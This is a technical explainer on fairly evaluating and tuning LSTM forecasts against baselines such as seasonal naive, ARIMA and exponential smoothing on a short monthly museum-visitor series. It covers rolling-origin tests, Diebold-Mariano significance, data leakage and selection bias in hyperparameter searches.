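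The baselines need the same chance to perform well as the LSTM. If the LSTM gets 24 months of data and the regression only three, the LSTM may win only because its input includes last year's value. *How Biased is Time Series Forecasting* (2025) criticises a similar habit in research on newer networks, where most comparisons fix the input at 96 steps whether or not that suits every model.

Tuning can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Position*, Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025) tested DLinear, a simple linear forecaster, on weather data. Its mean squared error was 0.198 with the settings that all models shared and 0.168, or 15% lower, after they tuned its input length and other settings. A new network with an error 10% lower than the untuned version's would still be less accurate than the tuned version.

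The models being compared should also be trained on the same loss. Hewamalage and colleagues describe papers that train only their own model on absolute errors, train its rivals on squared errors, and then score everything by absolute error. Training on squared errors pulls a forecast towards the mean, while training on absolute errors pulls it towards the median, and the mean and median differ when a few months are exceptionally busy.

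### Rolling-origin evaluation

The simplest test holds out the last 18 months, so the model is trained on months 1 to 82 and forecasts months 83 to 100 in one go. Each of the 18 forecasts is for a different number of months ahead, so only one is for the next month. The forecasts also cover the year unevenly. Month 83 is a November and month 100 an April, so the test includes November to April twice and May to October once.

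Rolling-origin evaluation repeats the test from many starting points. If the museum wants forecasts up to a year ahead, it works like this:

1. Train every model on months 1 to 60 and forecast months 61 to 72.
2. Record each error along with how many months ahead the forecast was.
3. Add month 61 to the training data, retrain, and forecast months 62 to 73.
4. Carry on until the training data end at month 88 and the forecasts cover months 89 to 100.

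Each of the 29 starting points, or origins, gives 12 forecasts, which makes 348 in total and 29 at every distance. That is about 19 times as many as the single holdout gives, but not 19 times as much information, because the forecasts cover only 40 different months and each month from 72 to 89 is forecast twelve times. If the museum closed for repairs in month 80, the closure would distort twelve scores.

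The early origins also put the LSTM at a disadvantage. At month 60 it has 48 training windows, compared with the 88 it would have in real use, while the shorter history doesn't affect the seasonal naive forecast. Comparing the models at each origin would show whether the LSTM starts behind and steadily catches up. If it does, the average score understates how well it would do next year.

Training data can grow with each origin, as here, or keep a fixed length by dropping the oldest month each time. Hewamalage and colleagues recommend a growing training set for short series. Dropping old months makes more sense when the museum has changed so much that data from its early years would make the forecasts worse.

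Retraining at every origin takes 290 LSTM runs with ten seeds. Moving the origin three months at a time reduces this to 100 runs, with 10 origins and 120 forecasts. All the models should follow the same retraining schedule. Forecasting software usually refits ARIMA at every origin, whereas people often train a neural network once and then only feed it new values, which gives ARIMA an advantage if the series is changing.

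Hewamalage and colleagues suggest a different test for short series, ordinary k-fold cross-validation, in which each part of the data serves once as the test set. They allow it for models that use only a fixed number of past values and leave no pattern in their errors. They consider it usually unsuitable for RNNs, because the internal state carries forward along the whole series. That objection arguably doesn't apply to an LSTM whose state is reset for each 12-month window, but a museum with rising visitor numbers would still be using 2021 data to predict 2019.

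### How much 18 months can show

The score from a short test is itself uncertain, and the amount is easy to calculate. Suppose the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The average absolute error is then $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80\sigma$, and the absolute errors have a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{1-2/\pi} \approx 0.60\sigma$. Over $n$ months, the relative standard error of the mean absolute error is

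$$\frac{\sqrt{1-2/\pi}}{\sqrt{2/\pi}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt n} \approx \frac{0.756}{\sqrt n}$$

For an 18-month test, the uncertainty in the measured mean absolute error is 17.8%. With $\sigma = 4$ thousand visitors, the model's true mean absolute error is 3.2 thousand, but one 18-month test could easily give 2.6 thousand and another 3.8 thousand. Reducing the uncertainty to 5% would take about 230 months, or 19 years, of test data.

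Errors in successive months are usually related, which makes the error estimate even less precise. A model that sets the museum's level too low in month 83 will probably be too low in month 84 as well, so the second error adds little new information. If each absolute error has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before it, 0.25 with the one before that and so on, the relative standard error rises from 18% to about 30%, roughly what six independent months would give.

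Comparing two models on the same months recovers some of the lost precision. Suppose the LSTM has a mean absolute error of 3.0 thousand over 18 independent months and the seasonal naive forecast has 3.5 thousand. If the two sets of errors were unrelated, the gap of 0.5 thousand would have a standard error of 0.82 thousand. But the same unexpected changes affect both forecasts, and subtracting one model's absolute error from the other's in each month cancels much of that shared effect. If the absolute errors have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the gap falls to 0.38 thousand. The gap is then 1.3 standard errors from zero, which could still easily happen by chance. A gap of this size would need more than 40 independent months to be significant at the usual 5% level.

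The Diebold-Mariano test, which Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995, extends this paired comparison to errors that are related over time. For each test month, $d_t$ is one model's loss (its squared or absolute error) minus the other's. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026), which compares machine learning with older methods on Canadian unemployment and inflation, gives the statistic as

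$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\left(\hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_k\right)/n}}$$

Here $\bar d$ is the average difference, $\hat\gamma_0$ is the variance of the differences, $\hat\gamma_k$ is the covariance between differences $k$ months apart, and $h$ is the forecast horizon in months. For forecasts one month ahead, the sum disappears, leaving an ordinary paired test. The errors of twelve-month-ahead forecasts made one month apart share eleven months of the same surprises, and the sum accounts for the resulting correlation.

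A standard correction for small samples multiplies the statistic by

$$\sqrt{\frac{n+1-2h+h(h-1)/n}{n}}$$

and compares the result with Student's t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. For 18 one-month-ahead forecasts the factor is 0.97. In the example above the statistic becomes 1.29, and two equally accurate models would produce a value at least that far from zero about 21% of the time. For the museum's 29 twelve-month-ahead forecasts the factor is 0.60, so even a raw statistic of 3 shrinks to 1.8, short of the 2.05 needed. By comparison, *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), a study of inflation forecasts, describes its 204 to 208 test points as modest.

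*Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026) explains that when two models have the same average gain, the test gives a stronger result for the one whose gain varies less or comes in shorter runs. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024) found that the test can mislead badly when the differences are very persistent. Naive baselines are a likely cause of this persistence, since their errors can drift for long stretches. The paper recommends checking how strongly the differences are correlated over time before trusting the test.

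A test on the amount of data a museum has will often find no significant difference in accuracy between the models. That doesn't prove they are equally accurate, but the forecaster still has to choose one, and the simpler model takes less computation and is easier to explain.

### How false wins arise

An LSTM can also beat a baseline because information from the test months leaked into training, for example through scaling. Suppose the forecaster scales the counts to run from 0 to 1 using the highest and lowest of all 100 months. If the lowest count is near zero, the training months peak at 60 thousand and a test month reaches 75 thousand, the scaled training data peak at about 0.8. The full series must reach 1, so the training data show that a test month will set a new high. An unpenalised linear regression gives the same forecasts on any scale, but an LSTM's results can change with the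 scale, so the leak can help the LSTM without helping the regression.

That effect is probably mild, but removing the seasonal pattern with whole-series averages can do more damage. The museum's record contains eight Mays. If one of them is in the test period and had 8 thousand more visitors than expected, it raises both the May average and the forecast for that month by 1 thousand, so one eighth of the surprise leaks into the forecast. Smoothing the whole series before splitting it causes the same kind of leak. In each case, recomputing the statistics from the training months at every origin shows whether the LSTM still has a lead.

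Shuffling the windows is a cruder mistake, because overlapping windows are strongly dependent samples, as *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* (2026) notes. If the forecaster shuffles the museum's 88 windows and sets aside 18 for testing, about 96% of the test windows have an immediate neighbour in the training set. The network may then have to predict month 49 after training on a window that contains month 49 as an input, and filling a gap between known months is easier than forecasting.

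Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, trained a 64-unit LSTM on 1,462 days of temperature records. After 50 epochs, its typical error was 8 to 10% lower with random splits than with splits in time order. Some of that gap may reflect different test days. They also compared cutting the series into windows before the split with cutting it afterward. With ten-fold cross-validation, cutting first lowered the apparent error by 3.7% in the basic setup and by up to 20.5% for forecasts further ahead. With one split in time order, the effect was at most 5%, and in one case cutting first raised the error.

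The small effect of an ordered split makes sense, because a forecaster in month 83 knows what happened in month 82, so a test window may take its inputs from the training months. Albelali and Ahmed recommend cutting windows separately inside each part. This is safe, but with 12-month inputs, an 18-month test set would yield only six forecasts. The museum can let test windows reach back into the training months, as long as no training window extends past the origin.

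A forecast that copies the last value can look excellent on a plot because its line has the same shape as the real series, one step late. Readers notice the small horizontal gap between the lines, but the error is the vertical gap. A model can also explain most of the variance without beating this simple forecast. In Albelali and Ahmed's temperature data the standard deviation is 7.35 degrees, so a typical error of 1.66 degrees corresponds to explaining about 95% of the variance. Repeating yesterday's temperature might do as well, but they didn't run that baseline because their question was about leakage.

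Plotting the forecast change, $\hat y_t - y_{t-1}$, against the actual change, $y_t - y_{t-1}$, shows whether a network is only copying the last value. If it is, the points lie along a flat line at zero. Its error will also be about the same as that of the naive forecast, so a comparison that omits this baseline hides the problem.

Even without data leakage, testing on only a few series can make an LSTM look better than its baseline by chance. An LSTM that is exactly as good as its baseline has a one in eight chance of beating it on all of three unrelated series. Prater, Hanne and Dornberger (2024), in *Generalized Performance of LSTM in Time-Series Forecasting*, cite a review in which half of the forecasting studies used three series or fewer. When they ran LSTMs on Libra, a benchmark of 400 varied series, the networks did not beat the median of its ten standard methods. The researchers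 kept mostly default settings, so tuned networks might have done better.

The choice of datasets can also determine which method appears best. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) ranked 13 methods on 13 datasets, then on subsets of them. With four selectively chosen datasets, 46% of the methods could appear to be the best, and 77% could appear in the top three. Testing on six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%. The museum has only one series, so its forecaster can't test on more datasets, but can at least run the LSTM with ten seeds and report the average and the spread. If results vary between seeds by as much as the LSTM's lead over the baseline, a single run is weak evidence that the LSTM is better.

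### A 2018 comparison of LSTM and ARIMA

Siami Namin and Siami Namin (2018), in *Forecasting Economic and Financial Time Series*, reported that an LSTM reduced ARIMA's error by 84 to 87% on average. They used twelve series with 368 to 1,698 observations each: five monthly stock indices, the Dow Jones index again at weekly intervals, and six monthly economic series. They trained on the first 70% of each series and tested on the last 30%. The data description has at least one inconsistency, because the S&P 500 series contains 811 monthly values but its stated period, January 1985 to August 2018, has only 404 months.

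ARIMA was the only baseline. It used the same order for every series, with five past changes, no past errors and no seasonal terms, and the researchers acknowledged that this might not be the best choice. They refitted it each time a new value arrived. The LSTM had four units and one fixed seed, and it went through the training data once. There was no naive forecast. The scores are root mean squared errors (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error:

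| Series | ARIMA | LSTM | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hang Seng index | 1,306.95 | 141.69 | 89% |
| S&P 500 index | 55.30 | 7.81 | 86% |
| US money stock | 30.23 | 3.17 | 90% |
| Dollar exchange rate index | 1.29 | 0.25 | 80% |
| Housing prices | 0.52 | 0.43 | 18% |
| Food and drink prices | 0.48 | 0.40 | 17% |
| Medical care prices | 0.81 | 0.80 | 1% |

The 84% figure for the economic series comes from averaging their RMSEs before comparing the models, even though the series have different units. The money stock makes up 84% of ARIMA's total RMSE, so the average mostly reflects that series. Averaging the six percentage reductions instead gives 47%. The financial figure, at 87%, is less affected by the averaging method.

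The stock results raise a more serious doubt. The S&P 500 typically moves by about 4% in a month, which is 55 to 60 points at its average level over the last 20 years of the data. ARIMA's error of 55.3 is therefore about the same as a naive forecast's would be. The LSTM's error of 7.8 would mean that it typically predicts the next month's index to within roughly half a percent, which is not credible for a four-unit network given only past prices.

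The paper's pseudo-code suggests what may have gone wrong. In the loop that makes the test forecasts, the test value at step $i$ is both the input and the value to be predicted. If the real program did this, the network received the answer as its input. The researchers note that they left out some steps, including the data transformation, so the fault may exist only in the printed version. But they also found that training for anywhere from 1 to 100 epochs made no consistent difference to accuracy, so the network's score probably came from something other than training.

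A naive baseline would have exposed the problem, because readers would have seen an LSTM seven times as accurate as a no-change forecast on a stock index. The 2018 result is very weak evidence that LSTMs beat ARIMA, though it doesn't show that ARIMA is better either. *A Comparative Analysis of Forecasting Financial Time Series* (2019), by the same group, compares ARIMA with LSTMs that read the data in both directions.

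### Recent critiques of benchmarks

In larger studies, the top-ranked model can also depend on a few results. Brigato and colleagues tuned DLinear and four newer networks on 14 datasets, training over 3,500 networks in total. Ranked by squared error, the models had average places between 2.93 and 3.21, where five equally good models would each average 3. iTransformer had the lowest average error, at 0.57 against 0.71 or more for the others, but almost all of that lead came from a single dataset. Without that dataset, iTransformer and three of its rivals scored between 0.48 and 0.51. The fifth model failed to train properly on another dataset. In a smaller comparison on six datasets, leaving out one forecast distance at a time produced three different winners in four tries.

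They then built a model, iPatch, which achieved the best average rank of the six, but a Friedman test, which checks whether ranks differ by more than chance would explain, gave a p-value of 0.95. iPatch beat iTransformer on 11 of the 14 datasets. They counted this as significant at the 0.05 level, but an exact two-sided calculation gives a p-value of 0.057. It was also the only one of 15 pairwise comparisons that came close to significance, so it could easily be luck. *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (Brigato, Morand and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to eight models and about 5,000 networks and again found that small changes to the setup could overturn the rankings.

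The rankings in the 2025 study have little bearing on the museum, because the five models don't include an LSTM and the smallest dataset has 7,588 time points. The fragility of those rankings is relevant, though, so the museum's forecaster can leave out one test year or one forecast distance at a time and see whether the LSTM still leads.

Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026), in *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, object to the leaderboards. They ask what has improved when a model lowers the squared error by 0.003, and they want researchers to judge whether forecasts preserve trends and seasons and lead to better decisions. A few windows with abrupt shifts can dominate the average error, so they also suggest examining errors window by window, which is easy with 29 origins.

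Judging forecasts by their structure is riskier because it can lead to preferring the ones that look realistic. The best forecast for a random walk from a fixed origin is a flat line, which looks wrong to almost everyone. If the museum mainly needs enough staff on its busiest days, the forecaster can choose a numerical measure of that, such as the average shortfall in the three busiest months of the year, before running any models.

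## Tuning an LSTM with little validation data

Before training an LSTM, the forecaster has to choose its settings, called hyperparameters. The usual method is to train the model with several values and compare the errors on a validation set. The museum can spare about 12 months of data for validation, in addition to the months it needs for testing.

### What each setting does on a short series

The figures below assume the same split as before, with 76 windows for training and 12 for validation.

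| Setting | What it controls | Effect on the museum's LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Units | How many numbers the network can store | 4 units have 101 weights and 16 have 1,169 |
| Layers | How many LSTMs sit on top of each other | A second layer of 16 units adds 2,112 weights |
| Window length | How many past months the network reads | Going from 12 to 24 months costs 12 windows |
| Learning rate | How far each update moves the weights | Too high and the error jumps about; too low and training ends early |
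| Batch size | How many windows go into each update | A batch of 16 gives 5 updates per epoch; 76 or more gives 1 |
| Dropout | What share of values training sets to zero | With 4 units, a 20% rate hits at least one of them 59% of the time |
| Epochs | How many passes training makes through the data | Too few miss the seasonal pattern; too many fit the noise |

Learning rate, batch size and number of epochs have to be judged together. On the same training set, 100 epochs can give 500 updates with a batch size of 16 but only 100 with a batch size of 76. A forecaster who raises only the batch size also reduces the number of updates, and may attribute the worse score to the wrong setting.

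The learning rate probably matters most, although little of the evidence comes from short series. Hewamalage and colleagues call training algorithms extremely sensitive to it in their 2019 guidelines for RNNs. They found that the number of units barely affected accuracy, but they searched only between 20 and 50 units and trained each network on many series. *DeepBooTS* (2025), which describes a newer, non-recurrent forecasting network, also found the learning rate the most influential setting and batch size a minor one. The number of units may matter more with little data, since *TFKAN* (2025), which tests another non-recurrent network, found that the network's width affected accuracy more on smaller datasets.

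The best window length depends on the data. *Finding Time Series Anomalies using Granular-ball Vector Data Description* (2025) uses an LSTM to detect unusual stretches of a series, not to forecast. Two or three layers generally worked well. Short windows were best on one collection of series, and windows of 50 or 100 steps were best on another. On daily data, Hewamalage and colleagues compared their rule of 1.25 seasonal cycles with a rule of 1.25 forecast horizons. The forecast-horizon rule gave longer windows and more accurate forecasts. For a museum that forecasts 12 months ahead, both rules give the same window length.

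Lists of settings often leave out the starting value of the forget gate's constant $b_f$. If $b_f$ starts at 0, the gate starts near 0.5, which is too low to retain a yearly pattern. *A Deep State Space Model for Rainfall-Runoff Simulations* (2025) starts $b_f$ at 3, which puts the gate near 0.95 and keeps about 56% of a stored value after 12 steps. The museum can copy this without using any validation data.

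### How ARIMA and exponential smoothing avoid the problem

ARIMA and exponential smoothing have settings too, such as the number of lags or the type of trend. Forecasting software usually chooses them with an information criterion, which estimates the error on new data from the training error and the number of parameters. The most common one for short series is the corrected Akaike information criterion, AICc. For normally distributed errors, and leaving out a constant that is the same for every model, it is

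$$\text{AICc} = n\ln\left(\frac{\text{RSS}}{n}\right) + 2k + \frac{2k(k+1)}{n-k-1}$$

Here $n$ is the number of observations, RSS is the sum of squared training errors, and $k$ is the number of estimated parameters, including the error variance. Lower values are better.

The $2k$ comes from the earlier result for linear regression that each parameter widens the gap between the training error and the error on new data by a fraction of about $2/n$. Multiplying an error by $1 + 2/n$ adds about 2 to $n\ln(\text{error})$, so adding 2 for each parameter turns the training error into an estimate of the error on new data. The last term corrects this approximation, which makes the penalty too small when $k$ is large compared with $n$.

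The two autoregressions used earlier to show the cost of a parameter, with 3 and 24 lags and $n = 90$, give these values:

| | 3 lags | 24 lags |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared training error | 15.29 | 11.56 |
| $n\ln(\text{RSS}/n)$ | 245.4 | 220.3 |
| $2k$ | 10 | 52 |
| Small-sample correction | 0.7 | 22.3 |
| AICc | 256 | 295 |

The 24-lag model fits the past better by 25 points, but its penalty is about 64 points higher, so AICc picks the 3-lag model. In the `forecast` package for R, `auto.arima` first uses a statistical test to decide whether to difference the series, then fits a range of orders and keeps the one with the lowest AICc. The `ets` function also uses AICc, to choose among models with different types of error, trend and season. Both functions use all 100 months to fit the models and to choose among them.

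A forecaster can't use AICc to compare ARIMA with exponential smoothing, or models with different amounts of differencing, because their likelihoods aren't calculated from the same data in the same way. Those comparisons need rolling-origin errors. Picking the lowest of many AICc values can also favour a model that scored well by chance, just as a validation search can.

AICc doesn't work for LSTMs, either. An LSTM with 4 units has more weights than there are windows in the museum's data, so the denominator of the last term becomes negative. Even with 3 units and 64 weights, the network would need a squared training error less than 1/300 of the 3-lag model's to get a lower AICc. This penalty is far too harsh, because early stopping keeps a network from using much of its freedom, but there is no way to work out the right value of $k$ from the number of weights. The LSTM's settings therefore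 have to be chosen on validation data.

### Why the best validation score is too good

Suppose a forecaster tries 12 equally good settings whose validation scores have independent, normally distributed errors. On average, the setting with the best score will look about 1.63 standard errors better than it is. This gap is about 0.85 standard errors with 3 settings and 2.25 with 50.

For the museum this bias could be large. If the true mean absolute error is 3.2 thousand visitors, as before, a score from 12 independent months has a standard error of 0.70 thousand. The setting with the best score would then appear to have an error of about 2.1 thousand, 36% too low.

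The real bias is smaller because all 12 settings face the same 12 months. If any two scores have a correlation of $\rho$, the score of setting $i$ is

$$\text{score}_i = \mu + \text{SE}\left(\sqrt{\rho}\,c + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,e_i\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the true error, $c$ is luck that all the settings share, and $e_i$ is luck that belongs to one setting. If the validation months happen to be calm, $c$ lowers every score by the same amount and doesn't change the ranking. Only the $e_i$ decide which setting wins, so the bias shrinks to $1.63\sqrt{1-\rho}$ standard errors. With a correlation of 0.9, which is plausible for versions of one network, that is 0.52 standard errors, and the winner appears to have an error of 2.8 thousand.

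Scoring settings on the same months also makes them easier to rank, but small gains remain hard to detect. With the same correlation of 0.9, the difference between two settings' scores has a standard error of 0.31 thousand, so one setting has to be better by about 0.6 thousand, or 19%, for the difference to be reliably detectable. Brigato and colleagues reduced squared error by 15%, and so typical error by about 8%, when they tuned DLinear on weather data. A gain of that size would be too small to detect reliably on 12 months.

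Two large studies measured how often such searches fail. *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting* (Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares, 2021) compared ten ways of choosing among 50 autoregressive models on 3,111 series, nearly all with at least 500 observations. Each method chose a model using the first 70% of a series, and the rest was used to see which model was really best. The methods picked the best model only 7 to 10% of the time, compared with 2% for a random pick. Wrong picks raised the error by only 0.28 to 0.58% on average, presumably because many of the 50 models were almost equally accurate. The increase was considerably larger on shorter series. A badly chosen learning rate could also raise an LSTM's error by much more than this.

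Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, studied how often a search ends with a worse setting than one it had chosen earlier, which they call overtuning. This happens, for example, when a search switches from a setting with a validation error of 3.3 and a true error of 3.2 to one with a validation error of 3.0 and a true error of 3.4. They re-analysed the records of several large tuning studies, leaving out the 38.5% of searches that could barely improve on the first setting. About 60% of the rest showed no overtuning, but in about 10% the final setting was no better than the first.

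In a closer analysis of 14,400 searches, the odds of overtuning were 3.3 times as high for a neural network as for a penalised linear model. The odds were 47% lower with 5,000 rows of data than with 500, and 38% lower with repeated cross-validation than with a single validation set. None of the data was time series, and the smallest datasets had over five times as many rows as the museum has windows, so the museum's risk is probably higher.

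Kratzert and colleagues report that, even with nine years of daily validation data for each river basin, validation scores could not reliably identify the model that would do best in the test period.

### Seeds

The seed sets the LSTM's initial weights, so the same settings give a different score with each seed. Suppose changing the seed moves the museum LSTM's validation error by 0.2 thousand visitors on average. If the forecaster runs each setting once, the difference between two settings has a standard error of 0.42 thousand, which combines 0.31 from having only 12 months and 0.28 from the seeds. Using three seeds per setting reduces the total to 0.35, and using ten reduces it to 0.32. Using more than three is hardly worth the time during the search, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from having so few months.

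The effect of the random seed varies widely between studies. *Entropy Guided Dynamic Patch Segmentation for Time Series Transformers* (2025) trained a Transformer with five seeds and fixed settings. On one of its hourly electricity-transformer datasets, the squared error for the shortest forecasts was 0.385 with a standard deviation of 0.004, and the largest standard deviation it lists is 0.013. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) repeated the search and training of five kinds of network with three seeds. The leading networks stayed the same, but exact rankings changed. Across 20 pairs of network and dataset, the squared error typically varied by 0.007 between seeds, and by 0.052 at most. These benchmarks have far more data than the museum, so they probably understate how much the museum's results would vary.

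Some researchers treat the seed as one more setting to tune. For its LSTM benchmark, *Process-Aware AI for Rainfall-Runoff Modeling* (2026) trained with ten seeds for each of four window lengths, then kept the run with the best validation score in each river catchment. This selection doesn't bias the test score, because the test years played no part in it. But the winning seed may have led by luck, and the other runs are discarded. Averaging the forecasts of all ten seeds for the chosen window length would use more of the runs.

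### Nested validation

A score that helped choose the settings can't also serve as the final test. Nested validation repeats the search inside every step of the rolling-origin test:

1. At month 60, train each setting on months 1 to 48 and score it on months 49 to 60.
2. Retrain the winner on months 1 to 60, forecast months 61 to 72 and record the errors.
3. Move forward three months and repeat the whole search.

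With 10 origins, 12 settings and three seeds, the search takes 360 runs. Training the selected setting with ten final seeds at each origin adds another 100. The result measures the whole procedure, including the search, rather than any single setting. If the selected setting keeps changing from one origin to the next, the validation months probably aren't enough to distinguish between the settings.

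A faster version searches once, at month 60, and keeps the settings fixed for every later origin. This takes 36 runs for the search and 100 for the test. The test is just as fair, but the search had only 36 training windows, so it may favour a smaller network than the museum could use with all 88.

Setting aside another block of months just to pick the final model is probably a bad idea. Schneider and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which a separate selection set made the chosen models worse because it left less data for the hyperparameter search.

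### What tuning one LSTM per river basin cost

Kratzert and colleagues tuned a separate LSTM for each of 531 US river basins, in two steps:

| Step | Settings | Combinations | Runs per basin with three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8, 16 or 32 units; dropout of 0, 20, 40 or 50% | 12 | 36 |
| Second | Four learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.005; batches of 128, 256 or 512 | 12 | 36 |

The two-step search took 72 runs per basin, or 38,232 in total. Training 10 final models per basin added 5,310 runs. Trying every combination of the four settings would have taken 432 runs per basin. Splitting the search avoided most of those runs, but it assumes that the best number of units doesn't depend on the learning rate, which was fixed at 0.005 in the first step.

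In the first step of the search, each network was scored on the validation years after every fourth of its 100 epochs, and only its best score counted. Each basin's winner was therefore chosen from 300 scores, 25 for each of 12 candidates. Taking the median of three seeds at each check removes some of the luck from this choice.

The pooled model, which learned from all 531 basins together and was more accurate on average, took only 10 runs because its settings came from earlier work. Each run was much longer, since every epoch covered all the basins. If the second search step also ran for 100 epochs, the per-basin search still made about 24 times as many passes through a basin's data as the pooled training did. That count excludes the earlier search that found the pooled model's settings. *A Deep State Space Model for Rainfall-Runoff Simulations* uses nearly the same settings, with 256 units,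 40% dropout and 30 epochs, so one search has served several studies. Nobody has published equivalent settings for a single series of museum visits.

### The 2019 guidelines for recurrent networks

Hewamalage and colleagues tested how well standard RNNs forecast without expert tuning. They trained dozens of versions on data from six forecasting competitions, training each network on many series. They tuned nine settings with SMAC, a search program that uses earlier scores to choose which values to try next, and ran 50 attempts per model. They validated on the last part of each series, equal in length to the forecast horizon. They then retrained on all the data with ten seeds and took the median forecast.

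They recommended using an LSTM with one or two layers and removing the seasonal pattern first, unless all the series share the same pattern and dates. Removing it cut the sMAPE of their recommended LSTM from 15.3 to 10.4 on one set of short monthly series. They warned against strong weight penalties and heavy input noise, which could stop the network from learning anything. They also preferred COCOB, a training algorithm that sets its own learning rate, so the museum would not have to choose the most sensitive setting itself. However, COCOB's lead over the more common Adam was not statistically significant.

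The paper's recommended LSTM beat both automatic ARIMA and exponential smoothing on the monthly set just mentioned but lost to both on the other three monthly sets. On tourism series, for example, its sMAPE was 21.1, compared with 19.0 for exponential smoothing. The paper reports that an RNN beat the two statistical methods on every dataset except the monthly M4 series. However, this compares them with the best of dozens of RNNs, picked after the test errors were known, which introduces the same selection bias, this time on the test set.

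For 57 monthly series, the LSTM needed about an hour on 25 processor cores, two thirds of it for tuning, while ARIMA took 85 seconds and exponential smoothing 42. Computers have become faster since 2019, so the LSTM would now take less time, but the shortage of validation data would remain.

### A 2025 table of LSTM configurations

Rather, Joy and colleagues (2025), in *Kolmogorov Arnold Network vs Long Short Term Memory Performance*, compared LSTMs with Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs), which learn the shape of their internal functions. Their list of LSTMs, part of which came up earlier in connection with overfitting, seems to favour small, shallow ones. The errors are RMSEs on stock prices scaled to run from 0 to 1:

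| Layers | Units | Output function | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | tanh | 0.0807 | 0.0745 |
| 2 | 20 | tanh | 0.0804 | 0.0792 |
| 3 | 20 | tanh | 0.0802 | 0.0835 |
| 4 | 100 | linear | 0.0841 | 0.0829 |
| 5 | 100 | linear | 0.0942 | 0.1010 |
| 6 | 100 | linear | 0.1059 | 0.1062 |
| 6 | 50 | linear | 0.1073 | 0.1074 |
| 6 | 20 | linear | 0.1018 | 0.1080 |
| 6 | 20 | tanh | 0.1183 | 0.1179 |

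Depth made the clearest difference. With 20 units and the tanh output, going from three layers to six raised the test error from 0.0835 to 0.1179. The number of units hardly mattered at six layers, where 20, 50 and 100 units all gave test errors between 0.106 and 0.108. The deep networks fit the training data poorly, perhaps because they needed more updates than they got. All the networks trained for 25 epochs at one learning rate. The paper's rule for sizing its KANs implies 650 to 699 training windows, so each network got only 550 to 600 updates.

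The differences among the shallow networks are too small to trust, because each row is a single run. When the researchers repeated some 10-unit networks, the standard deviation was between 0.0035 and 0.0073, so the gap of 0.0047 between the first two rows could easily be chance. In the repeated runs, a 100-unit network with 283,701 weights beat a 10-unit network with 3,171. The figures for the 100-unit network can't all be right, though, because the paper gives a standard deviation of 0.0221, and seven runs with a mean of 0.0459 and a best of 0.0385 can't have one above 0.020.

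The researchers acknowledge that they shuffled the windows before splitting them, scaled the prices using the test data, didn't fix the random seed for the LSTMs, and didn't run a naive forecast. The table supports starting with one or two layers, but it provides little evidence about how many units to use.

### An order of work for a small budget

With 12 validation months, the museum's forecaster can afford to choose perhaps two or three settings. This order spends the validation data on the ones most likely to matter:

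1. Let the software choose an exponential smoothing model and an ARIMA by AICc, using months 1 to 48, and score them on months 49 to 60 with the seasonal naive forecast.
2. Fix whatever has a sensible default: one layer, 8 units, a 12-month window, a batch size of 16, no dropout and a forget-gate constant of 3. Train the network to predict the difference from the seasonal naive forecast.
3. Try learning rates of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.01 on the same months, with three seeds each and early stopping. This takes 9 runs.
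4. At the best learning rate, try 4 and 16 units, then 20% dropout, again with three seeds each. This takes another 9 runs.
5. Keep the smallest network unless a larger one beats it by more than the standard error of the difference, measured month by month.
6. If the LSTM is still clearly behind the best baseline, use the baseline. Another 50 settings would mostly find a luckier score.
7. Otherwise, freeze the settings and the typical number of epochs, and run the rolling-origin test from month 60 onwards with ten seeds at each of ten origins, averaging the ten forecasts.

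The whole plan takes 118 runs, compared with 820 for repeating the river-basin search at each of the ten origins. Anyone reporting the result should also state how many settings they tried, including any abandoned early, so readers can judge how much of the LSTM's lead could be luck.

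## Judging how much of a noisy series can be predicted

An LSTM that trails exponential smoothing after tuning may still have poor settings, or the series may hold nothing more to learn. For a given set of inputs, the expected squared error of a forecast has three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y-\hat y)^2\right] = \sigma^2 + \left(\mathbb{E}[\hat y]-f\right)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\hat y)$$

Here $f$ is the best possible forecast. The first part, $\sigma^2$, is the irreducible error, which is the variance of the actual values around $f$. The second part comes from mistakes that every training run makes, and the third from mistakes that change with the training sample and the seed. In the earlier example, the museum LSTM's squared error of 22 consisted of parts of 16, 3 and 3, so no tuning could take it below 16.

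The irreducible error depends on the inputs. A jump in visitors looks random when the only input is past counts, but a list of planned exhibitions might explain it. Adding that list would reduce this error for every model that can use it, including linear regression.

### A random walk measured with noise

Nobody can observe the floor of a real series directly, but for a simulated one it follows from the settings. Sunil and Balasingam use a random walk that the observer sees only through noisy measurements:

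$$x_t = x_{t-1} + v_t, \qquad z_t = x_t + w_t$$

The hidden level $x_t$ takes a random step $v_t$ with variance $Q$, and each measurement $z_t$ adds an error $w_t$ with variance $R$. In one setting, $Q = 0.00001$ and $R = 0.001$, so the measurement noise has 100 times the variance of the steps.

Repeating the last value gives an error of $v_{t+1} + w_{t+1} - w_t$. Its variance is $Q + 2R = 0.00201$, because the error includes the noise in both the old and new measurements.

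A better forecaster keeps a running estimate of the hidden level. Suppose the estimate has error variance $P$ just before a new measurement arrives. The best response is to move it a fraction $K = P/(P+R)$ of the way towards the measurement, which cuts the variance to $PR/(P+R)$. The level then takes another step, which adds $Q$. After many months $P$ settles at the value where the two effects balance:

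$$P = \frac{PR}{P+R} + Q \quad\Longrightarrow\quad P = \frac{Q+\sqrt{Q^2+4QR}}{2} \approx 0.000105$$

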